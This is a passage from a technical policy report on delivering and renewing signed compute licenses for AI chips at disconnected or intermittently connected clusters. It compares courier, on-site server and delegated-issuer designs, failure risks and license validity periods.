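A month's numbered licenses for all 10,000 chips in the classified cluster would fit on one disc. The harder part is establishing who produced the disc, who has handled it since, and whether it holds anything besides licenses. Petrie mentions carrying storage devices as an emergency measure but gives no procedure, so the one below is a suggestion. It draws on three existing systems: the US Army's distribution of encryption keys, the signing ceremonies for the internet's address system, and a software company's license renewals for disconnected customers.

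### From the chip list to the receipt

1. The site's license custodian lists the device ID of every chip that needs a license and marks any changes since the last delivery. A second person checks a sample against the racks. Both sign the list, which becomes the inventory record.
2. If the authority needs this list, or nonces from the chips, a security reviewer checks the file and copies it to a disc. The release form records the disc's serial number and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
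3. A registrar at the issuing authority checks the site's digital signature on the request and phones the custodian to compare hashes. The registrar then compares the device IDs with the list of approved chips and logs each approval or refusal.
4. Several key holders, none of whom can sign alone, unlock the signing key while a witness follows a written script. The signing computer logs every license it produces.
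5. A dispatcher copies the licenses to a new disc and seals it in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The courier signs a custody form, as does anyone who takes the bag over.
6. An import officer at the site compares the bag with the form, scans the disc on a computer that has no connection to the cluster, and logs the result.
7. Two technicians load the licenses and keep a list of any chips that refuse theirs.
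8. The custodian writes a receipt with the disc's serial number and the number of licenses loaded. The reviewer clears it, and the authority files it with the signing log.

With numbered licenses, the site can skip the second and third steps unless its chips have changed. The reviewer and the custodian should be different people, because a custodian who reviewed their own request could send out anything. Appointing the custodian in writing would also help prevent later arguments over who was responsible. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) shows that a checklist for US defense sites already requires a written appointment for whoever holds encryption keys.

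The receipt can be a single sheet of paper, which is easy to review. It shows the authority that the disc arrived, but a custodian who was saving the licenses for later could sign the same receipt.

### What a thief would gain

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that licenses could be cryptographic keys that act as "temporary passwords", but an ordinary password must be kept confidential because it works for anyone who learns it. A signed license for one chip mainly needs integrity, which means that outsiders can't alter it without the recipient noticing. Someone who stole the courier's disc could use its 10,000 licenses only on the 10,000 chips they were issued for, which are inside a guarded building.

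The theft would still delay the delivery and reveal the device IDs. Encrypting the disc would hide the inventory, but the site would then have to keep a decryption key safe. A commercial site that doesn't mind disclosing its chip count could reasonably leave the disc unencrypted.

Because each license works only once and on one chip, the authority can also send two identical discs with different couriers. The second disc gives the site no extra computing time and adds little risk of disclosure if both discs are encrypted. An extra copy of a secret key, by contrast, would give a thief another chance to steal the key.

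The key that signs the licenses must stay secret, because no courier procedure would detect licenses signed with a stolen copy. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

### Protecting the signing key

The internet's Domain Name System translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the system's records, and trust in those signatures starts from a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps this key secure and usually uses it at four ceremonies a year. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, it typically uses each ceremony to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

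Verisign, which manages the working keys, submits its request a month or two before the ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Three of seven designated officers must then take part before the hardware will use the root key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), these officers can't have ties to Verisign or to the organizations that run the ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also lists separate roles for an administrator, safe controllers, and internal and external witnesses. The organizers allowed four hours for the ceremony of August 12, 2026, and kept the next day free as a backup. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the script, signing logs and camera footage.

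A licensing authority could copy most of this, perhaps with officers from different agencies or governments. It could also copy the early signing dates. In February 2020, staff found a faulty safe mechanism the day before a ceremony (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). They considered moving to a complete replica facility in Virginia (Davies, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020), but they repaired the safe and held the ceremony in California three days late (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The signatures were for the quarter beginning in April, so the staff still had more than six weeks to spare.

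Two months later, because of the pandemic, the staff signed material for three quarters in one session. They released it one quarter at a time, according to ICANN's *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign*. *SKR 2021-Q1 Transmitted to Verisign* (Pavez, 2020) reports that the last set went out that November. A licensing authority could likewise sign a year's numbered licenses at once and send the cluster one month's supply at a time. This would save eleven signing sessions without giving the site a year's permission in advance.

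The unreleased licenses would have to be kept secret, because a corrupt official could pass them to the site. Under a similar rule, IANA must protect signatures made unusually far ahead and withhold them until they are within 180 days of expiring.

The comparison with licensing is weaker in other ways. Witnesses can't usefully read out 10,000 licenses, so they would have to check a total and a hash against the approved list. An authority licensing a secret site couldn't publish the footage. The root key's guardians commit only to being able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow for a cluster with challenge-response licenses after a power cut. The cluster's licensing authority would need key holders on call.

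Even experienced teams depart from the plan. One officer wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that the 57th ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. At the August 2026 ceremony, the staff signed alternative sets of material in case the root key replacement had to be paused or reversed.

That replacement shows how hard it could be to recover from a stolen licensing key. According to DNS-OARC, a research organization for operators of the system, the new root key appeared publicly in January 2025, was due to start signing on October 11, 2026, and should fully replace the old one in January 2027. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes smooth progress, but the change was planned, and most users receive it through software updates. The public key in Petrie's 2024 licensing design is part of the firmware, so a courier could bring the cluster a new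 key. The main 2025 design builds the key into the chip's wiring, so the owner would have to replace all 10,000 chips unless the designers had included a spare key.

### Lessons from military couriers

Military encryption keys expire, and new ones have to reach units that may be hard to contact. Under the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), each unit's commander appoints an account manager who receives, stores, issues and destroys the keys. The manager often loads them into a fill device, a portable machine that carries them to radios and other encryption equipment and records each transfer. The recipient checks the delivery against a standard form and signs the form, and the manager keeps the original. Managers count the most closely controlled items every six months, and auditors inspect Army accounts every two years.

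For top secret keys, at least two authorized people must be present, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. A separate courier service carries classified material on regular routes. If those routes can't meet a deadline, a unit can pay for a special shipment.

The license custodian could adopt these forms and counts with few changes. The arrangement for special shipments would also be useful for deliveries that can't wait for the monthly transfer. But hand delivery, which the classified cluster would rely on every month, isn't the Army's first choice. The Army mainly distributes keys electronically, partly because this is faster and avoids the risks of sending people to remote places.

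It wouldn't need all the Army's precautions, however, because a lost license does much less harm than a lost encryption key. The Army relaxes its accounting for keys that are still encrypted. One courier is probably enough for a sealed disc of licenses. The two-person rule is more useful when the authority signs the licenses and when technicians load them.

The Army can also extend its own deadlines. If a replacement key can't reach a unit, the commander may authorize the unit to keep using the old one, in some cases even if the old key is compromised. A chip can't keep using an expired license. The authority should also give a license custodian's signature less weight than the Army gives its account manager's, because the custodian works for the organization that the license restricts, while the account manager protects the Army's own secrets.

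### A monthly exchange of files

F5, a company that sells networking and security products, already exchanges license files with disconnected customers. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes the steps, which repeat every 30 days. The customer downloads a usage report from the isolated system and carries it, for example on a USB drive, to a computer with internet access. That computer sends the report to F5 and receives a signed file with the new expiration date. The customer carries this file back and uploads it to the isolated system, which checks it and displays the license status.

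This is good evidence that a monthly round trip can be an ordinary office task. F5 also tells customers to check after each transfer that the files haven't changed. But most of its disconnected licenses have no grace period, which would be risky for the classified cluster. If the site admitted a disc with a 30-day license on the first of every month and had no reserve, its chips would stop for a day in each 31-day month.

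F5's report also reveals much more than a license request needs to. It contains usage statistics and system details, which a reviewer at a classified site would probably refuse to release. The procedure licenses one software system, so it doesn't show how to deliver a separate license to each of 10,000 chips.

Palo Alto Networks' *Offline Licensing for an ESXi HSF Cluster* describes a process closer to numbered licenses. Customers download a license file in advance and upload it to a local server, which distributes licenses to a cluster of software firewalls. The instructions don't include a monthly report. But like F5's, these are commercial licenses, and the vendor doesn't have to plan for a government that wants to defeat them.

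### Checking the disc on arrival

In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware spread undetected through classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, disclosed this in a 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs* and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The malware reached the classified networks even though they were separated from the internet, because people carried drives between computers.

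Delivering licenses by courier would create another opportunity for the same kind of attack. The disc would arrive on a predictable date from a sender the site trusts, and staff would be under pressure to load it before the chips stopped. The import station should therefore be a separate computer that accepts only license files. After checking the files, the import officer could copy them to the site's own media, so the courier's disc never enters a computer in the cluster. Staff could also restore the station from a clean copy after every delivery, in case a disc had infected it.

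The import officer needs the authority to reject a disc even if doing so stops the cluster. Army staff who receive a defective key must report it and wait for instructions instead of destroying it. The site should likewise keep a rejected disc, because investigators may need to find out whether it was damaged or part of an attack.

The disc shouldn't go back with the courier either. Storage media that have held Army keys keep the highest classification of any key they held, and a classified site would probably treat a disc from its own computers at least as strictly. The courier can carry back a paper receipt instead.

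### Five days, and what can go wrong

The timetable below fits the five-day round trip assumed for the classified cluster. It includes a request, which the first delivery of numbered licenses would also include, and assumes the courier normally needs a day to reach the site. In both delayed cases, the site allows a special transfer outside its monthly schedule.

| Day | On schedule | Site rejects the disc | Courier is two days late |
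|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Custodian submits the request for review | Same | Same |
| 1 | Reviewer clears the request and registrar authenticates it | Same | Same |
| 2 | Key holders sign the licenses and courier leaves | Same | Same |
| 3 | Disc arrives | Disc arrives | Disc is still on the way |
| 4 | Import officer accepts the disc | Import officer rejects the disc and authority sends another | Disc is still on the way |
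| 5 | Technicians load the licenses | Second disc arrives | Disc arrives |
| 6 | Reviewer clears the receipt | Import officer accepts the second disc | Import officer accepts the disc |
| 7 | Authority files the receipt | Technicians load the licenses | Technicians load the licenses |

The authority can replace a rejected disc quickly because it still has the signed files and doesn't need another ceremony. In either delayed case, if the old licenses ran out on day 5, the cluster would lose two days of work. That is 480,000 accelerator-hours, or about $960,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Without a special transfer, the disc would wait for the next monthly slot and the chips would be idle for about 30 days more than planned, a loss of 7.2 million accelerator-hours, or $14.4 million. A reserve of unused licenses would reduce or prevent either loss.

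Sending a second disc with another courier from the start would cover most late arrivals and damaged discs. It wouldn't help if the authority had put the wrong device IDs on both. The dispatcher could catch that mistake by checking every license against the approved list before sealing the bags. The site could also reserve a backup day for imports, as the organizers of the root-key ceremonies do. One day wouldn't be enough for the late courier in the table, though.

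None of the three precedents provides a staffing figure that applies directly to the cluster. In the estimate below, the four-hour signing session comes from the August 2026 ceremony, and everything else is an assumption.

| Task | People | Hours each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and check the chips | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Review the request | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Authenticate the request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
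| Sign the licenses | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Prepare and seal the disc | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Carry the disc | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Scan the disc | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Load the licenses | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Prepare and clear the receipt | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **66** |

Monthly deliveries would take about 790 person-hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. Signing a year's licenses in one session would reduce this to about 530. Weekly deliveries with a signing session each time would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. At an assumed $100 an hour, one monthly delivery costs $6,600 in staff time, whereas an idle day costs $480,000 in lost computing. The site would therefore save very little by cutting back on checks or spare discs.

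The loading estimate assumes that software passes each license to the right chip. If a technician did this by hand at one minute per chip, the job would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, which is nearly as long as a monthly license lasts.

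## Using on-site servers and intermittent links

To avoid weeks of loading licenses by hand, a large site needs an on-site machine that passes each license to the right chip. This machine can be a relay server, which only stores licenses and hands them out, or a delegated issuer, which has its own signing key and can issue licenses up to a quota. If a restarted chip needs an answer to a fresh nonce, a delegated issuer can supply it within minutes or hours, while a relay has to wait for the authority. However, a delegated issuer also puts a signing key in the building of the organization that the licenses restrict.

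A relay resembles the manufacturers' servers in Petrie's 2024 plan, which would distribute licenses but not sign them. That way, the manufacturers couldn't approve a license by accident, and the regulator wouldn't have to run much of the technical infrastructure. Petrie also thinks manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

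### Renewal through a relay server

With numbered licenses, a renewal at the classified cluster might run as follows:

1. The import officer copies the month's licenses to the relay, which sorts them by device ID and license number.
2. Before a chip's allowance runs out, the computer that houses the chip requests another license from the relay.
3. The relay sends the lowest-numbered license that the chip hasn't used.
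4. The chip checks the license and adds the new allowance, and the relay records the delivery.

After a power cut, technicians start the relay first so that it can give each chip a spare license as the chip boots. The local network could deliver all the licenses in seconds. If each chip also keeps one spare in its own storage, the cluster can restart even when the relay is broken. The site can also run a second relay with the same files, and the authority can send duplicate discs.

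A relay is less useful with challenge-response licenses. In Petrie's 2025 design, a small controller on each chip could collect the nonces from that chip's security blocks. Petrie suggests that processor cores already on NVIDIA's chips might serve as the controllers. The relay could then combine the nonces from all 10,000 chips into one file for the security reviewer. This would save handling time but wouldn't avoid the round trip, so the classified cluster would still be idle for at least five days after a power cut.

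### Renewal through a delegated issuer

A delegated issuer can answer the nonces on site:

1. The chip sends its nonce over the local network.
2. The issuer checks that the chip is on its permitted list and that enough quota remains.
3. It signs a license, deducts the amount from the quota and adds an entry to its log.
4. The chip checks the license and starts work.

Nothing leaves the site during a renewal. The authority only has to send a new quota from time to time, perhaps on the monthly disc.

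The chip also needs a way to recognize the issuer's key. The authority could sign a certificate, a short statement that gives the issuer's public key and lists what the issuer may sign. The chip would check the certificate with the authority's public key, then check the license with the issuer's key. Petrie's designs don't include the certificate check. A firmware update might add it to the 2024 design, but the 2025 design would need a change to the security block's circuits.

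Recovery time after a power cut depends on how many signatures the cluster needs. An issuer that produces 1,000 signatures a second would take about ten seconds to relicense a 10,000-chip cluster if each chip sends one request. If every security block sends its own request, signing would take 2.8 hours with 1,000 blocks per chip and about 28 hours with 10,000. In the 10,000-block case, chips would wait about 14 hours on average if the issuer finished one chip before starting the next. The cluster would lose 140,000 accelerator-hours, compared with 1.2 million in a five-day round trip.

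### NVIDIA's on-site license server

NVIDIA already runs a similar system for some of its software. Customers can get licenses from NVIDIA's cloud or from a Delegated License Service (DLS), a server on their own premises that NVIDIA describes as "fully disconnected" from its licensing portal. The NVIDIA setup guide for version 4.0.0 gives a procedure for air-gapped networks:

1. The administrator pre-registers the server, which is irreversible, and copies down its ID, name and description.
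2. Someone enters these details in the portal from a connected computer.
3. The customer assigns a set of licenses to that server and downloads them as a file of up to 20 MB.
4. The administrator uploads the file to the server by hand.
5. The administrator copies a configuration token, which identifies the server, to each machine that will use a license.

The outbound message is a few short lines, which a security reviewer could read in a minute, whereas F5's monthly procedure requires a usage report. The customer can download NVIDIA's first file for an air-gapped server only once, so an issuing authority should keep a copy in case a courier loses the disc.

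Once the file is in place, machines borrow licenses from the server over the local network and return them when they finish, so other machines can use them. Customers can also install a license file directly on a machine with no network connection, which is closer to a pre-issued license.

The license file is valid for up to three years from download, while an individual loan is much shorter (NVIDIA uses 12 hours in its capacity estimates). If an issuing authority used the same figures, its stopping time could be three years, because the local server could keep renewing 12-hour licenses until the file expired. Short local licenses would still help against theft, since a chip would stop soon after someone took it away from the server.

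The capacity estimates suggest that ordinary hardware could handle the classified cluster's local traffic. With 12-hour loans, a server with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory could support about 32,000 machines. A server of this size took 8 minutes and 42 seconds to handle a simulated rush of requests from 10,000 machines. NVIDIA calls the rush figures illustrative, and they don't include the thousands of signatures per chip that some designs need.

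Customers can connect as many as nine servers so that another takes over if the main one fails. The main server continually sends the others its records of who has borrowed which licenses. NVIDIA warns that if a customer has only two servers and one fails, the other becomes a single point of failure. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 4.0.0 also lets customers run several copies of the server under Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers.

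Two known faults would matter at an isolated site. According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a machine can't get a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. A common cause is a missed daylight-saving change on one of them. An air-gapped site can't correct its clocks over the internet, so it needs its own reliable time source. The second fault occurs when temporary virtual machines lose power without shutting down properly (NVIDIA, 2025). Their licenses stay on loan for seven days, so a site where this happens often can run out. NVIDIA recommends lending licenses for shorter periods, and shorter chip licenses would also waste less allowance at each restart.

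The site must also keep the server itself secure. NVIDIA aims to release a security update within 90 days of a vulnerability being reported, and sooner for the most urgent ones. An air-gapped site would have to import each update through its usual checks.

However, NVIDIA's system licenses software and doesn't control whether a GPU can compute. According to NVIDIA, customers doing AI work need the license server only when they use the drivers that make a GPU available to virtual machines. For some graphics products, NVIDIA relies on the license agreement alone and has no technical lock.

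Where the drivers do enforce the license, they can slow the work severely. NVIDIA's *Licensing* says that a virtual machine without a license runs normally for 20 minutes, then drops to an idle level of computing performance. One that had a license but lost contact with the server gets seven days by default, and a customer with an on-site server can change this period. Another NVIDIA page says that its enterprise software "runs with or without a valid license server connection", which is consistent with *Licensing* only if running very slowly counts as running. These grace periods are designed for paying customers with technical problems. An authority that let the site choose its own grace period would have little control over when the chips stopped.

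### Limiting a delegated issuer

The authority would need stricter limits than NVIDIA's, because it would be giving a signing key to the organization it wanted to restrict. The table lists suggested settings for the classified cluster, assuming its chips use random nonces. A chip-day is one day's permission for one chip.

| Part of the issuer | Suggested setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Holds the key and checks every limit before signing | Keeps staff from copying the key or bypassing the limits |
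| Permitted devices | The cluster's 10,000 device IDs | Excludes undeclared chips |
| Total quota | 325,000 chip-days a month | Limits how much computing the issuer can approve |
| Certificate | Expires after 35 days | Keeps a quiet site from saving up its quota |
| Append-only log | One entry per license, with a hash of the previous entry | Reveals altered or missing entries |
| Two key holders | One from the site and one from outside it | Requires both to agree before anyone changes the limits |

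A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing its key. Petrie recommends certified modules for the authority's own keys. Using one at the licensed site is riskier, because the owner could have years of physical access to it.

Such a module protects the key from copying, but doesn't necessarily prevent misuse. If software on an ordinary server checked the quota, someone who took over that server could make the module sign anything. The module therefore has to check the limits itself and record the used quota in memory that nobody can reset. This is the same problem as license reuse on a chip, but the site only has to solve it on one machine instead of 10,000.

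The quota of 325,000 chip-days assumes that the issuer signs one-day licenses. Running every chip for a 31-day month takes 310,000 chip-days. If each chip restarts every 100 days on average, as assumed earlier, the month's 3,100 restarts will each waste about half a day of allowance, adding 1,550 chip-days. A blackout at the worst moment would waste another 10,000, for a total of about 321,600.

In a month with no restarts, the site would have 15,000 chip-days left over, enough to run the whole cluster for a day and a half. With seven-day licenses, the site would need about 391,000 chip-days, and the surplus would run the cluster for roughly eight days. Daily licenses are therefore safer, but they need more signatures. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks, one day's licenses would take 28 hours to sign at the assumed rate, so the site would need at least two modules. Each new quota should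 replace the old one so that the surplus doesn't grow every month.

Expiry is difficult to enforce because a chip can count its own clock cycles but may have no trustworthy source for the date. The module could have a battery-powered clock and stop signing after 35 days. But if someone extracted the key from the module, the chips would keep accepting licenses signed with it. Numbering the licenses would partly solve this. For example, the authority could limit the certificate to licenses 25 to 30, and a chip that had already used number 30 would reject any more from that issuer.

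Chips that use random nonces benefit most from a delegated issuer, but they can't enforce this limit. Chips with numbered licenses could enforce it, though 100 spare fuse bits would last only about three months with daily licenses. These chips also need an issuer less, and a relay with a stock of longer licenses would usually be enough.

Linking each log entry to the previous one reveals a change in the middle, but an owner could still delete the last few entries. To make such deletions detectable, the site could add the newest entry's number and hash to the paper receipt it sends after each delivery. An inspector could later compare the full log with those receipts.

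Routine renewals shouldn't need approval from the two key holders, because chips may restart in the middle of the night. The key holders could approve larger changes, such as adding a replacement chip to the permitted list or releasing emergency quota. If both worked for the site's owner, requiring both approvals would protect against one dishonest employee but not against the owner.

### What an attacker could do with each server

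An attacker who took over a relay could delay licenses or withhold them until the chips stopped. Like a dishonest courier, the attacker couldn't forge or alter a license, but could waste the site's reserve of numbered licenses by sending the highest number first, which would make the lower ones useless.

The site could protect itself with a sealed backup disc of licenses numbered higher than any on the relay. The authority would have to count these licenses as permission the site could use. Alternatively, the chips could accept only the next number in sequence, but then one missing license would stop a chip until a replacement arrived. Operators should also read each chip's remaining allowance directly, since a compromised relay could report that everything was normal.

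A delegated issuer gives an attacker more to steal. Someone who took it over after ten days of normal use would get the remaining quota of about 225,000 chip-days. If the limits hold, that is enough to run the cluster for another 22 days. The attacker couldn't use the quota on chips outside the permitted list.

The remaining quota would last much longer on a few stolen chips. If a thief took 1,000 chips together with the issuer, the quota would cover each chip for 225 days, but the module would stop signing after 25 days, when the certificate expired. Limiting each chip to one license per day, with a small allowance for restarts, would prevent the thief from collecting several months' licenses before then.

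The damage could be much greater if the limits failed. An attacker who reset the quota counter could keep signing until the certificate expired. Someone who extracted the key could license any chip that accepted it, perhaps indefinitely. Petrie's suggestion of separate keys for different batches of chips would help, because the authority could ensure that only the cluster's own chips accepted the issuer's key.

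A backup issuer would keep the site running if the main one broke, but two issuers with the same quota could each issue licenses for the full amount. They could share a running total, as NVIDIA's linked servers share their records, but if the connection failed, each might count only its own licenses. Separate quotas would be simpler. The backup could hold 50,000 of the 325,000 chip-days, enough to run the cluster for the five days needed to get a replacement.

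### Renewing over an unreliable link

An intermittently connected site can use a relay to store requests until its link works. When the link opens, the relay sends the requests and receives any licenses that are ready. It should keep each request until the chip has accepted the license, so it can resend the request if a transfer is interrupted. The relay could store attestations in the same way, but they might be several days old when the authority reads them.

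Suppose a remote company cluster also has 10,000 chips, and its link works for 30 minutes a day at one megabit per second. If each chip sends one 200-byte request, sending all the requests takes 16 seconds, and the answers take about as long to return. With 1,000 random nonces per chip, the answers total 640 MB, but the link can carry only 225 MB in each direction per window. That is enough for about 3,500 chips, so a full renewal needs three daily windows.

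The relay should then prioritize the chips closest to expiry. It also needs a record of which chips work together, because a training run that uses 2,000 chips may stop if even one of them does. Renewing all the chips for one run would be more useful than renewing some from every run. In normal operation, the site could avoid most of this competition for renewals by renewing a third of its chips each day.

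A chip that restarts while waiting for a license creates a new nonce, which makes its earlier request out of date. At the restart rate assumed above, about 2% of chips would restart during a two-day wait. About 200 of the 10,000 licenses would therefore be useless, and those chips would have to send new requests.

A remote site might use a satellite link every day, rather than only in the emergencies Petrie had in mind. Numbered licenses could work even with a receive-only antenna. The authority would broadcast the same encrypted file several times, and the site would keep the first complete copy. A ship could then renew its chips' licenses without sending a signal that might reveal its position. This is an inference from the license format, and neither of Petrie's papers proposes it.

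### The chance of missing seven days

Suppose each successful window restores every chip's allowance to seven days. If each daily window fails 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that seven particular windows all fail is 0.3<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.02%. But a run of seven failures could begin on almost any day, so the chance of at least one such run in a year is about 5%. An authority that licensed 100 similar sites should expect around five stoppages a year.

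A courier could prevent most of these stoppages, but only by leaving before the chips' licenses run out. If the round trip takes five days, the site has to call the courier after the second missed window. At a 30% failure rate, it would call about 23 times a year. With a three-day round trip, the site could wait until the fourth missed window and would call about twice a year.

Most of those calls would prove unnecessary because the link would recover first. But by the earlier estimates, one idle day costs more than 70 deliveries, so the site should still call early, even if travel to a remote place makes each delivery several times more expensive.

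The 0.02% figure is too optimistic because real failures often share a cause. A storm that blocks the link today may still be there tomorrow, and an enemy who jams it will probably continue. Suppose the link still fails 30% of the time overall, but after one failure the next window has an 80% chance of failing. The chance that seven particular windows all fail rises to 0.3 × 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 7.9%, about 360 times higher. Without a courier, the site would stop nearly six times a year instead of about once in 18 years.

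| | Independent failures | Failures that tend to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Windows that fail overall | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that seven particular windows all fail | 0.02% | 7.9% |
| Expected stoppages per year without a courier | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| Calls per year for a three-day courier | 2 | 11 |

One long outage can matter more than the average failure rate. If a link normally fails 28% of the time and jamming also blocks it for ten days each year, its overall failure rate is still about 30%. But unless a courier arrives, the chips will be idle for at least three days every year. Three days of idle time is a loss of 720,000 accelerator-hours, or about $1.4 million.

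The courier may fail for the same reason as the link. A blizzard can block a satellite signal and close the only airstrip, and a power failure at the authority's offices could delay both electronic and courier deliveries. Two satellite services may also depend on the same ground station. A site should therefore check what its main and backup routes have in common before multiplying their failure rates.

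The site should record the date and length of each outage as well as the yearly average, because these records can show how long outages usually last. But a site that has never been jammed can't use its records to estimate how long jamming would last. At a military site, jamming is also most likely during a conflict, when a stoppage would do the most harm.

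## Setting longer validity periods

Jamming, a blizzard or a late courier won't interrupt work at a disconnected site if its chips already hold enough allowance to run until the next license arrives, so the site will want long licenses. But a longer license also gives the site more time to compute after the authority refuses to renew it, so the two sides have to agree on how many days a license should last.

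### Two rules for the allowance

Suppose a disc reaches the classified cluster every 30 days. If each chip held exactly 30 days of allowance after a delivery, it would run out just as the next disc was due, and any delay would stop it. The chips need a reserve as well:

*Allowance held after a delivery = delivery interval + reserve*

With a 15-day reserve, each chip should hold 45 days of licenses. The first disc has to bring all 45 days, and later discs bring 30 each. If one disc is ten days late, the chips have five days left when it arrives, and the new licenses raise this to 35. If the following disc comes on schedule, 20 days later, the chips again have 15 days left, without the authority having to sign anything extra.

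The second rule gives the stopping time. Suppose the authority signs a month's licenses and decides the next day to approve no more. The disc is already on its way, and when it arrives the chips go back up to 45 days:

*Stopping time = return journey + all the allowance a chip can hold*

For a five-day journey, that makes 50 days. The allowance must include licenses on a relay server or in a safe, since the site can load those without asking anyone. The result is slightly cautious, because only three of the five days in the courier timetable come after signing. The authority might also be able to call the courier back, but it shouldn't plan on that.

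Cisco's software licensing already uses a validity period longer than the renewal interval. A product's identity certificate lasts a year, but the system renews it every six months, so if a renewal fails, there are still six months to fix the problem.

A 15-day reserve easily covers a courier who is two days late, but not a rejected disc if the replacement has to wait for the next monthly transfer. A site that never allows special transfers needs a reserve of just over 30 days, which raises its stopping time to about 65 days.

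Chips also need a margin for restarts, which wipe out the rest of the current license in Petrie's 2024 design. If the power fails just after a chip has started a 30-day license, it has only its 15-day reserve left and will stop halfway through the month. One spare 30-day license per chip would prevent this, but would raise the stopping time from 50 days to 80. Five-day spares would waste less, but a chip would then need 365 fuse bits to record five years of licenses. With 100 spare bits, each license would have to last at least 18 days or so to cover five years, even with no restarts.

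### What the cluster could compute after a refusal

The authority probably cares more about how much computation the site could do during a validity period than about the number of days in it. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and real programs achieve 40% of this, the 10,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day.

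| Days after the last signature | Allowance that permits this, with a five-day journey | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 50 | 45 days | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 90 | 85 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 365 | 360 days | 12.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

An authority could set license lengths using the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the European Commission can change this number without full approval from Parliament, so the authority should check the current figure first.

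The cluster would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. To keep it below that total after a refusal, the authority couldn't let the chips hold more than about 24 days of allowance. A single monthly delivery exceeds that limit, so this site can't meet it, whatever reserve the two sides agree on. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 289 days to reach the same total, so the authority could safely give it much longer licenses.

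However, the number of operations doesn't show what the chips were doing. The cluster could spend all 50 days answering analysts' questions with an existing model. But if a training run had already used nine-tenths of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the authority refused renewal, three more days would take it past the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats large training runs as only a rough proxy for dangerous development.

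The proxy also changes over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed for a capable model, so any fixed threshold will go out of date. A fixed license length has the same problem, and faster hardware makes it worse. If the owner replaced the chips with ones three times as fast, the cluster could do what used to take 50 days in under 17. The authority should therefore review license lengths whenever a site upgrades its chips.

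These figures assume that the chips halt when their allowance runs out. If they instead slowed to 1% of normal speed, as RAND proposed, the cluster would need almost eight years to perform another 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, and a 1% limit would make it take exactly 100 times as long. A 20% limit, close to what Ma and Forzani simulated with a single control, would allow the same work in under five months.

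### Calendar dates or metered use

The calculations above assume that each day of allowance lasts one calendar day, but Petrie's licenses have no expiry date. They limit the number of clock cycles in the 2024 design and the number of operations in the 2025 design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting an authority limit either use or time.

With metered licenses, the 50-day stopping time is correct only if the chips run continuously. A site that used its chips half the time could make 45 days of allowance last for 90. It could also leave unused licenses in a safe for years. The authority would know roughly how much computing the site could still do after a refusal, but not when the site would do it.

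Even the amount of computation is uncertain if the meter counts clock cycles. In 50 days, a program running at 40% of the chips' maximum speed would perform 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while one running at 60% would perform 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Counting operations on the chip would fix this, but Ansari calls it the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

A calendar license gives the authority a definite end date. Ordinary software for offline use often works this way. In 10Duke's *Support offline usage*, for example, a vendor sets a maximum offline period, such as 14 days, and the user can choose a shorter one. But an owner who could turn back an AI chip's clock could make an expired license valid again. To prevent this, the chip would need a battery-powered clock protected against tampering, and if that clock failed, an honest owner would lose the use of a working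 chip.

The choice between calendar and metered licenses matters most for chips that a site keeps idle as a backup. Suppose the classified site has another 1,000 accelerators, switched off, in case the main cluster fails. With calendar licenses, staff would have to replace the licenses every month even though nobody had used the chips. If staff fell behind, the backup wouldn't work when the site needed it. Metered licenses stored in a safe would still work years later.

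Metering doesn't suit every kind of backup, though. A chip that is switched on but idle may still use up a license that counts clock cycles. Under the main 2025 design, backup chips that had been switched off would have to wait for a round trip before starting.

If 1,000 idle chips each hold 45 days of metered licenses, they can perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the authority can't cancel. That is less than a tenth of what the main cluster could do in its 50 days, so the authority might reasonably accept it. The authority could also combine the two limits and allow 45 days of use within one year. Staff would then replace the backup licenses once a year instead of monthly, and the licenses would still expire.

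### Preventing stockpiles

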